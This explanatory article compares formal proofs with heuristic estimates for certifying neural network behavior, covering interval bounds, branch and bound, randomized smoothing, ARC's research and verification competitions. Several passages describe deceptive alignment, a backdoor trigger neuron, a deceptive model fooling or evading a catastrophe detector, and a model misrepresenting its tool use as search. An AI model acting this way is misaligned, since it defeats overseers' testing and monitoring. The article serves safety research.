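# Heuristic estimates and formal proofs as certificates of neural network behavior

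## Three ways to answer a question about a network

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. Its output for a given input depends on a further, usually enormous, set of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs on a set of examples are good. The weights are then fixed, and they determine the network's response to every possible input. But people can know the weights without knowing what they imply, just as they can know a set of axioms without knowing which theorems follow, so those who trained the network may have very little idea how it behaves.

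A *certificate* is evidence for a precisely stated claim about a network's behavior, in a form that a procedure can check or use. Researchers have proposed two kinds. A formal proof cannot be wrong about the property it covers, but that property is often too weak to be very useful. A heuristic estimate is a best guess deduced from the network's structure, with default assumptions filling the gaps. It is usually much closer to the truth, but anyone can overturn it by pointing out structure it didn't account for.

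Running a network answers a question about a single input, but claims about many inputs are harder to check. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier whose answer should stay the same when no pixel changes in brightness by more than 0.1. Infinitely many images fit that description, and even those a computer can store are far too many to run. So one has to run the network on a sample and generalize, prove a bound that holds for all of the images, or deduce an estimate from the weights.

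### One small network

Two neurons are enough to see how these approaches come apart. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let the input x be uniform on [0, 1], and take

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - h_2.$$

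Since x is never negative, neither ReLU changes its input, and the output is always (x + 1) − x = 1. Real networks are hard to analyze because cancellations like this are not obvious. Here we know the right answer in advance, so each method's errors are easy to see.

Sampling gives the right answer. If we run the network on a thousand randomly drawn values of x, it outputs 1 every time. By the usual statistical standard, this supports the claim that fewer than about 0.3% of inputs give any other output. It does not show that the output is always 1, or explain why it is 1.

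A proof has to cover every x at once, and the method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. If x lies in [0, 1], then h₁ lies in [1, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1]. Their difference is at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, which proves that the output lies in [0, 2]. This bound is true but not very informative, because the output could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second. Interval arithmetic doesn't track which values occur together, so the proof must allow for this case. Albarghouthi gives a similar example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but intervals prove only that it lies in [−1, 1].

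*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calls a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. A *sound* method therefore never certifies a false claim, and a *complete* method certifies every true claim of the kind it covers. An unsound verifier can miss violations. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that an incomplete verifier may raise false alarms. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. In this case, it cannot confirm that the output is at least 0.9, although it is. Its bound of [0, 2] is a *loose bound*, meaning one that is true but far from the actual value.

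People use intervals anyway because they take little computation. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool, reports that they take about two operations for each one in an ordinary run. One way to tighten the bounds is to cut the input range into pieces and bound each piece separately, a strategy called branch and bound. With n equal pieces, the bound in the toy network shrinks to [1 − 1/n, 1 + 1/n], so ten pieces prove that the output is at least 0.9. No number of equal pieces proves that it is at least 1, because 1 − 1/n is always below 1. The strategy becomes impractical when there are many inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, because cutting each of d inputs into ten pieces makes 10^d boxes.

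A better repair is to track how h₁ and h₂ depend on x. If x is written as 1/2 + ε/2, with ε in [−1, 1], then h₁ is 3/2 + ε/2 and h₂ is 1/2 + ε/2. The two ε terms cancel, and the proof gives exactly 1. Albarghouthi repairs his example in the same way. Looseness isn't limited to badly chosen examples. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for one simple dataset of three points on a line, no ReLU network of any shape is completely provably robust by interval analysis.

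Someone making a heuristic estimate starts from the same weights and works out typical values in place of extreme ones. The mean of h₁ is 3/2 and the mean of h₂ is 1/2, so the mean output is 1. That is exactly right and takes no assumption, because the mean of a difference is always the difference of the means. The spread is harder. Each neuron has variance 1/12 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and

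$$\mathrm{Var}(h_1 - h_2) = \mathrm{Var}(h_1) + \mathrm{Var}(h_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_1, h_2),$$

where the covariance, E[h₁h₂] − E[h₁]E[h₂], measures how far the two neurons move together. An analyst who has looked at each neuron only by itself does not know the covariance and needs a default. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the natural one: with no information about how X and Y are related, guess that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. The *presumption of independence* is this default of treating two quantities as uncorrelated until someone gives a reason for a correlation. It sets the covariance to zero and the variance of the output to 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

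The true variance is 0. The estimate can be corrected with the same fact that repaired the proof, which is that both neurons depend on the same x. Since h₁ = h₂ + 1, their covariance is 1/12, and the variance estimate falls to 1/6 − 2/12 = 0. The revised estimate, a mean of 1 with a variance of 0, describes this network exactly.

### What kind of wrong

Suppose a safety rule requires the output to stay at or below 1.5. The interval bound is correct, but it only limits the output to at most 2, so it doesn't show whether the network meets the rule. The heuristic estimate presumes that the output is a difference of two independent uniform numbers, and puts the chance of a violation at 1 in 8. The real chance is zero. The estimate had the mean exactly right, but its spread was wrong until someone corrected it.

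That error was on the safe side, but the presumption of independence can also err in the other direction. If the minus sign becomes a plus, the output is h₁ + h₂ = 2x + 1. The presumption of independence still gives a variance of 1/6, but the true value is now 1/3. It also puts the chance that the output exceeds 2.9 at 0.5%, when the true chance is 5%. Intervals give [1, 3], which is the exact range. Which method does better depends on how the parts of the network are related, which nobody knows at the outset.

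This kind of reasoning is *defeasible*, meaning that further considerations can change its conclusion even if no step was a mistake. Christiano and colleagues give an example from number theory. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of consecutive primes up to N, and infinitely many pairs overall with probability 1. But one number in every such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. They explain that the probabilities in such an argument account only for chance, not for the possibility that someone will later notice a correlation. Likewise, the number attached to a heuristic estimate used as a certificate does not include the risk that the estimate missed some structure.

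### Why testing is not enough

Sampling is fine for many purposes. It requires no understanding of the network, and its error is easy to calculate. The reason to want more is that a network might fail only on inputs that no test contains.

This can happen by accident. Albarghouthi cites the finding that slightly vandalizing a stop sign can cause an autonomous vehicle to miss it, which a test set of clean signs would not have revealed. It can also happen on purpose, through a *backdoor*, which is hidden behavior that appears only on inputs carrying a secret trigger. We can put one in the toy network by adding a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x − 0.999999), with a weight of ten million in the output. The output is still 1 for nearly every x, but it is 11 at x = 1. A thousand random tests have roughly a 0.1% chance of hitting the trigger. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 12], which at least does not rule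 out the bad outputs, and someone estimating from the weights can see that the third neuron is active on one input in a million. Anyone can spot that neuron by eye, but an attacker could hide a backdoor better in a large network.

In *deceptive alignment*, a model behaves well in training and testing because it aims to be deployed, and would behave otherwise later. This requires no attacker, and the trigger is whatever the model takes as a sign that testing is over. Passing more tests is poor evidence against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model would pass them too. This is part of why the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the 2022 paper and most of the work on heuristic explanations of networks, has studied backdoors. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the group's overview, treats a backdoor as a formal stand-in for deceptive alignment. In *A Mike's-Eye View of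 ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writing for himself says that the group's estimates should never assume that unseen behavior looks like behavior already seen. The rule applies to the network's inner components as well as to its final outputs.

Sampling is slow when failures are rare, even if nobody has hidden them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that occurs only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling whole runs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC's example assumes that we already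 understand the network's structure well enough to know the conditions are independent, and gaining that understanding would be the hard part.

People who prefer proof are concerned about this kind of risk. Their methods can prove claims about probabilities as well as claims about every input. For example, Boetius and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network's output is unsafe. They argue that in high-risk applications, bounds that hold with certainty are preferable to statistical confidence intervals.

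### How the debate began

Alan Turing verified a factorial routine instruction by instruction in 1949, as Albarghouthi recounts, and researchers began using interval arithmetic to verify neural networks around 2018. The dispute over whether proof is the right aim for large networks is more recent, and ARC has been involved in most of it.

In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues observed that the kind of deduction used in proofs can also produce uncertain, revisable estimates, and that mathematicians routinely make such estimates without a formal account of how they do it. They credited the mathematician Terence Tao with essentially the same formulation. They posed the open problem of finding an estimator (an algorithm that turns such arguments into best guesses) that accepts good arguments but not spurious ones. They knew of no estimator with even the basic properties they wanted.

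Two years later ARC funded work on formal proofs instead. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how some very small language-model-style networks did their task and used that understanding to prove bounds on their accuracy. They found that shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds. Much of the looseness came from small leftover errors that no one could explain, because a proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way.

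If ten thousand errors each lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a proof with no information about how they combine must allow for a total of 100. But if the errors are independent and uniform over that range, their total has a standard deviation of about 0.58.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the proofs in 2024, calls provable guarantees for large neural networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC argues that a proof must account for every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behavior in question, and that it is notoriously hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately. ARC instead proposes assuming a lack of structure by default and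 revising the estimate whenever someone points out structure.

This forecast is about large networks, but the experiments behind it used one-layer networks on a toy task. Gross and colleagues, who ran the experiments, were more cautious. They left larger models to future work and, citing the 2022 paper, suggested that relaxing worst-case bounds to heuristic guarantees might be one way to avoid the compounding errors. ARC is still pursuing its agenda. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its returning executive director made techniques for finding mechanistic explanations of network behavior the main focus of the next six months and called the agenda "an ambitious bet".

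## Stating the claim to be certified

Before anyone can prove "this model is safe" or estimate whether it is true, someone has to restate it as a mathematical claim about a quantity, such as "the probability of a harmful output is below one in a billion". This means choosing which quantity to bound, over which inputs, and what counts as a harmful output.

Whether a network passes can depend on which quantity the claim is about. Suppose the output of the toy network with the backdoor should stay at or below 1.5. Its worst-case output is 11, which is above the limit, but its average output is 1.000005, which is below it. The probability that the output exceeds 1.5 is just under one in a million, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often people will run the network and how much harm each failure does.

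Gross and colleagues chose the average, and Boetius and colleagues chose the probability. The worst-case claim is the strongest, but it is usually false for a chatbot that accepts any text. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that people often find jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training) shortly after a release. One jailbreak refutes a claim about all inputs, so the claim for such a chatbot has to be about probabilities instead.

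Language models complicate this because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces the bad behavior, and uses it to define several risks. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries. The behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when each of the n queries runs once.

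These measures can differ enormously. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is one in a million and the behavior frequency is zero for any higher threshold, but the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. This also matters in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to safety-trained models thousands of times and got harmful answers to many that had looked safe on a single try.

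A developer might care less about failures it already knows how to handle. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet found. The claim requires a distribution of tasks, a function that marks an output as a failure, another that decides whether the failure is new, and a tolerance. A model could fail often and still satisfy the claim, as long as its failures were of kinds already seen.

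### ARC's catastrophe detector

ARC's version of the claim is about rare disasters. Its 2024 example is an AI engineering assistant M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C reads the action and returns 1 if it would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it would not. D is a probability distribution over project descriptions. The number to keep small is

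$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))] = \Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

The two sides are equal because C only returns 0 or 1. If C is a neural network, C and M together form one larger network, and the safety question becomes one about that network's average output. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic in this sense.

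In *Competing with sampling*, ARC also treats this number as a training target. One optimizer adjusts D to make the number larger, while another adjusts M to make it smaller. D can therefore describe a red team's search for inputs on which the model misbehaves, instead of ordinary use. That search has some probability of success even if the team has never found such an input. ARC wants D to cover even inputs that nobody can produce. For example, a model might act catastrophically only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a factoring challenge. Developers would want to remove that behavior without first factoring RSA-2048.

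According to ARC, running C on every output and blocking the bad ones may be impractical because C might take much longer to run than M. Blocking an action could also be a catastrophe if the situation is urgent and there is no safe fallback.

The formulation has two weak points: C may be wrong, and the expectation may be far too small to measure by sampling. ARC's default plan is for C to be a weaker AI system that people trust. It would get more time than M, question M about its suggestions, run experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand, but a smarter M might still fool it.

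How much this matters depends on how C fails. ARC expects a deceptively aligned model to occasionally mistake a test for a real situation, and thinks a benign model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated. Suppose the deceptive model slips once in a trillion inputs. If C catches one slip in a hundred, the measured rate is 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 10⁻¹², which is inaccurate but may still distinguish the two models. If M can identify catastrophic actions that C never detects, it can take only those, and the measured rate is zero for both models. False alarms can also hide the difference. If harmless outputs cause C to return 1 once in a billion inputs, false alarms outnumber the slips a thousand to one, and the two models again look alike.

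ARC hopes to repair C with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looked harmless for an unusual reason, for instance because M had chosen it to look harmless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Winer, reports that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose C is perfect, and a tester draws N independent inputs from D and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

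$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand of its use in medical trials where no patient had suffered a given harm. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts for AI tests: 29 runs without a failure bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 below 1%, and 2,995 below 0.1%. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many runs, so a claim of at most one failure in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion. Even at a rate of one failure in a billion, a service that answers a billion queries a day would fail about once a day.

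Test sets are far smaller than this. One well-known benchmark of harmful requests has 520 prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, calculates that 520 prompts without a failure bound the failure rate at 0.57%, and that 2,100 bound it at 0.14%. A clean record can also be weak evidence of improvement. The odds that a model fails on 0.1% of prompts rather than 0.05% are multiplied by 0.77 after 520 clean prompts, which is a small change. In Kaur's view, benchmarks are large enough for harms that occur 1% of the time, but orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophes.

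Even three billion runs would support the claim only if the runs were independent and the tester chose the stopping rule in advance. Five hundred rewordings of the same ten requests are not five hundred independent trials. Someone who restarts the count after every failure, without changing the model, will eventually get N clean runs in a row from any model that doesn't always fail. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, getting 2,995 clean runs in a row takes about twenty attempts on average. Li and colleagues address the stopping problem with a bound that holds simultaneously at every step of testing, so a developer can check it after each run and stop when it is low enough.

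The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from D, so a model that never fails on those inputs can still fail on every other input. ARC wants to replace the three billion runs with an estimator that achieves the same accuracy with less computation, but the estimator would also need a description of D.

### Inputs that no formula describes

The input distributions that matter in practice are ones like "the messages that people will send to a chatbot next month", a phrase that does not completely describe a distribution the way "a uniform random number between 0 and 1" does.

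The most direct approach is to use recent messages to represent future ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took about 1.3 million user conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 series models. For each conversation, they kept the text up to one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade that reply for misbehavior. They used the measured rates of misbehavior as predictions and compared them with the rates after release.

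The predictions in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were often good, with a reported median error of a factor of 1.5. The new models also had trouble distinguishing the simulation from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional test items. This matters a lot if the concern is that a model behaves well only when tested.

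The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as what the model's tools returned, rather than from changes in user behavior. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For a model that uses tools, D therefore has to include what the tools return as well as what users type.

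OpenAI also concedes that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate 5,000 times higher than one in a billion. Past traffic may not resemble future traffic after a major product change. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations. They can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chats, but using it raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

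Another approach is to generate the inputs with a model. In ARC's example, a generative model turns random noise into pictures of animals, and a classifier labels them. If we treat the two as one network, its input is random noise, whose distribution has a simple formula. The resulting certificate covers the generated pictures, but it applies to pictures of real animals only to the extent that the generator imitates them well.

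This is awkward for ARC, whose methods are supposed to avoid assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Studying a model's weights cannot reveal how often people ask for homework help. Winer answers that one may use samples to learn about nature but not about the model, because training has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to us, and "quite possibly to fool us", whereas nothing has optimized nature to do so. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data.

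His simplest case is an input that follows a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. One estimates the mean from samples, then deduces the model's average output over the whole curve. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails whenever the input exceeds 5, which happens about three times in ten million. A thousand samples will almost certainly contain no failure, and the rule of three can then only bound the failure rate at 0.3%. But the same samples locate the mean to within about 0.03, so anyone who can work out the threshold from the weights can typically estimate the failure rate to within about 20%.

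All of this assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve. If one input in ten thousand comes from some other source and exceeds 5, the failure rate is about 350 times the estimate, and a thousand samples have a 90% chance of containing no such input. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on problems of this kind. His distinction between nature and the model is also less clear once a model is in use, because some users choose inputs to make it fail, and those inputs are optimized against us even if nobody has poisoned any data.

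A deceptive model could exploit the same gap. ARC considers a system that knows it will receive a particular input that gives it a good opportunity to act catastrophically. If the testers can't think of that input or construct it, a low catastrophe rate on their distribution doesn't protect against a catastrophe on that input. ARC hopes to understand the input distribution as well as the AI system does, which is a demanding goal.

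### When the specification is wrong

Errors in C and D do the same damage to a proof as to an estimate. Let B be the event that an output really is catastrophic, whatever C returns. Then

$$\Pr[B] \le \Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] + \Pr[B \text{ and } C(M(x)) = 0].$$

A certificate of either kind covers only the first term on the right. The second term is the rate of catastrophes that C misses. If that rate is one in a million and a correct proof shows that C fires at most once in a billion runs, the real risk is about a thousand times higher than the certified number. An exact estimate of how often C fires would be just as misleading.

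Errors in D have a similar effect. Williams and colleagues had to exclude conversations with file attachments for technical reasons. Suppose such conversations make up 1% of a model's use, and someone proves that the model never fails on the other 99%. The overall failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

A worst-case claim doesn't depend on D, but someone still has to choose the set of inputs it covers. A proof about brightness changes of up to 0.1 per pixel doesn't cover a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels by much more. A car may therefore miss the sign without contradicting the theorem.

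Because heuristic estimates are defeasible, pointing out structure in the network can correct an estimate of how often C fires, but it can't make C a better definition of catastrophe. Observation after release catches some of these errors, and Williams and colleagues used it to discover that their calculator-hacking prediction was off by a factor of 21. But they used the same graders before and after release, so any kind of misbehavior that the graders can't recognize would be missing from both measurements, and the prediction would look accurate.

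Proof and estimation both depend on someone solving this problem. The guaranteed safe AI program, which aims to prove that AI systems meet safety specifications, needs the specifications first. ARC wrote in 2024 that it had not prioritized better definitions of catastrophe because it thought it was more likely to fail at estimating the probability of catastrophe than at finding a definition that made the estimate worthwhile. Winer now thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a model to. Answering it requires a mathematically well-defined function, however slow to compute, that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. That function would have to distinguish actions that make the world better from actions that merely persuade the user that the world is better.

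## Proving that outputs stay correct near a given input

Most work on neural network verification avoids the problem of defining harm by proving something much narrower, which is that no small change to one particular input changes the network's label for it. Researchers call this local robustness. Let f_j(x) be the network's score for label j, let x₀ be an image whose correct label is c, and let ε be the largest change allowed in any pixel. The claim is that

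$$f_c(x) - f_j(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq c \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon.$$

The difference on the left is the margin over label j. A verifier proves the claim by finding a positive lower bound on every margin. Someone only has to supply the correct label for x₀, without describing a distribution of inputs or defining a catastrophe.

### Ranges, lines and cases

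Consider a margin that depends on two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each of which can vary over [−1, 1]:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{margin} = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

The margin never falls below 0.5, so the claim is true.

Interval bounds fail to prove that the output stays correct. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [−2, 2], so each neuron lies in [0, 2], and the bounds guarantee only that the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. Each neuron's range is exact, but as in the earlier toy network, the verifier loses precision when it combines the ranges. It allows both neurons to equal 2 at once, which is impossible because h₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1, and h₂ only if x₂ = −1. In a deep network this can happen at every layer, with each later layer starting from ranges that are already too wide.

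Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs by bounding each neuron between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u], with l below zero and u above it, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l} \quad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ in } [0, 1].$$

A neuron whose range doesn't cross zero needs no approximation, because its ReLU is already a straight line there. In the example, the upper line for each neuron is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines cancels the x₂ terms and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, so the margin is now at least −0.5. This is better but still not a proof, because the bound is negative. All of the remaining looseness comes from the gap between the ReLU's bend and the line above it. At z = 0, the ReLU is 0 and the line is 1.

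The extra precision requires more computation. Before it can draw the lines, the verifier needs l and u for every neuron, and wider ranges leave bigger gaps. The verifier can also search for better values of α. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools that entered the field's annual contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, tightens its bounds by gradient ascent.

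Branch and bound removes the gap by considering cases separately. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0, and the line for h₂ gives a margin of at least 0.5. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but the bound is still −0.5, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The margin is 2.5 − 2x₁ in one case and 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ in the other. Both are at least 0.5, so the three cases together prove the claim.

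Splitting on neurons avoids dividing every pixel's range, but the number of cases can double with every neuron whose input range crosses zero. A hundred such neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron's input, the network is linear within each case and linear programming gives the exact answer, so the method is complete given enough time. In practice, good bounds settle most cases before every sign is fixed, so a tighter relaxation reduces the splitting needed.

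### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues built *Reluplex* (2017), an early exact verifier, by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex lets the input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies, and splits a neuron into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its 45 networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

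Katz and colleagues also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is hard because 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, can be translated into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds, so a network can count the failed clauses. The function x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them, so a few more neurons can rule out fractional values. An input with no failed clauses and no fractional values is a solution to the formula, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could solve 3-SAT quickly.

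Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. A sound but incomplete verifier, such as interval arithmetic, can still be fast, and a complete verifier could still be fast on the networks people care about. Even some networks translated from 3-SAT formulas can be verified in practice. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

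A single bad input refutes a robustness claim, and anyone can check it by running the network. But unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, no proof system has a short proof for every true robustness claim. Some proofs would then be too long to check in practice, even if someone gave them to the verifier.

### A theorem with a sampled premise

Randomized smoothing avoids case splitting by changing what the theorem is about. It builds a new classifier g from the network f. The label that g gives to x is the one that f gives most often when someone adds random noise to x:

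$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x + \delta) = c], \qquad \delta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for g. If f gives label c to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2, then g gives label c to every input within distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The proof bounds how quickly the share of noisy copies labeled c can fall as x moves. Among all regions that hold a share p of the noise, a half-space facing directly away from the move loses its share fastest. After a move of length r, that half-space still holds a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 until r reaches R. So the guarantee holds for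 any f, whatever its weights.

The premise about p comes from sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f assigns the label c to all of 1,000 noisy copies. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.993, which makes R about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, R rises to only about 1.91. At this confidence level, the procedure issues at most ten false certificates in 10,000 attempts, on average.

This is a much better use of sampling than running tests and finding no failures. The noise has a simple formula, so its distribution is known exactly, and the theorem covers every input inside the radius, including one that an attacker chose. But the certificate is for g, which takes more computation to use because each of its answers requires many runs of f. The network also has to classify noisy images well.

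The certified regions are small. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at radius 0.5. That radius lets one color value change by half its range, but a change spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image can move each value by only about a third of one brightness step. At radius 2, a 2020 method reached 28%, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the usual noise certifies only ball-shaped regions and several researchers have proved negative results about smoothing.

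### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, by finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool that mostly ran Claude Opus 4.8.

The 94% applies only to the competition's benchmarks, not to neural networks in general. Participants vote on which benchmarks to include, and the people who propose them often adjust the difficulty. In one benchmark, the claim to prove is that an object's label stays the same when the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimeter. Totals from different years aren't comparable. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, solving 2,575 problems, but that year had fewer benchmarks. On two image classifiers that appeared in both years, the share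 of problems it solved rose from 64.5% to 80%.

The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, though some let only a single pixel vary. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. One benchmark has two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. They use the same attention mechanism as language models, but their designers made them shallow and replaced a standard component to make verification easier. When every pixel could change by up to 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims, roughly the same share as the year before.

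Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, although it came tenth overall. The benchmark is a poor test of whether those answers are right, because its proposers had removed images with known counterexamples. Even a faulty verifier that always answered "robust" would probably go undetected.

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, and errors in their code can cause this even when the underlying mathematics is sound. Every claim in a 2025 benchmark was false, with a counterexample deliberately hidden in each, yet the results list 12 proofs from NeuralSAT and 18 from CORA. The 2026 results list 94 wrong or unsupported answers for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN.

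Another complication is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organizers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Another remedy is to prove the certifying program itself correct, as in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). That program's certified accuracy on handwritten digits was within 0.3 percentage points of the best result from unverified programs, but it trailed by about 30 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

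Nobody entered a chatbot-sized language model in the main track. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by members of the NeuralSAT team on bounds for large GPT models, but its subtitle begins with "Towards", which suggests that the work is preliminary.

### Certified and empirical robustness

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of validation images for which a verifier proves robustness. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under a set of attacks, such as the standard AutoAttack suite. It cannot be lower than certified accuracy, because no attack succeeds on an image with a correct proof. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, and better verifiers or attacks can narrow the gap without any change to the network.

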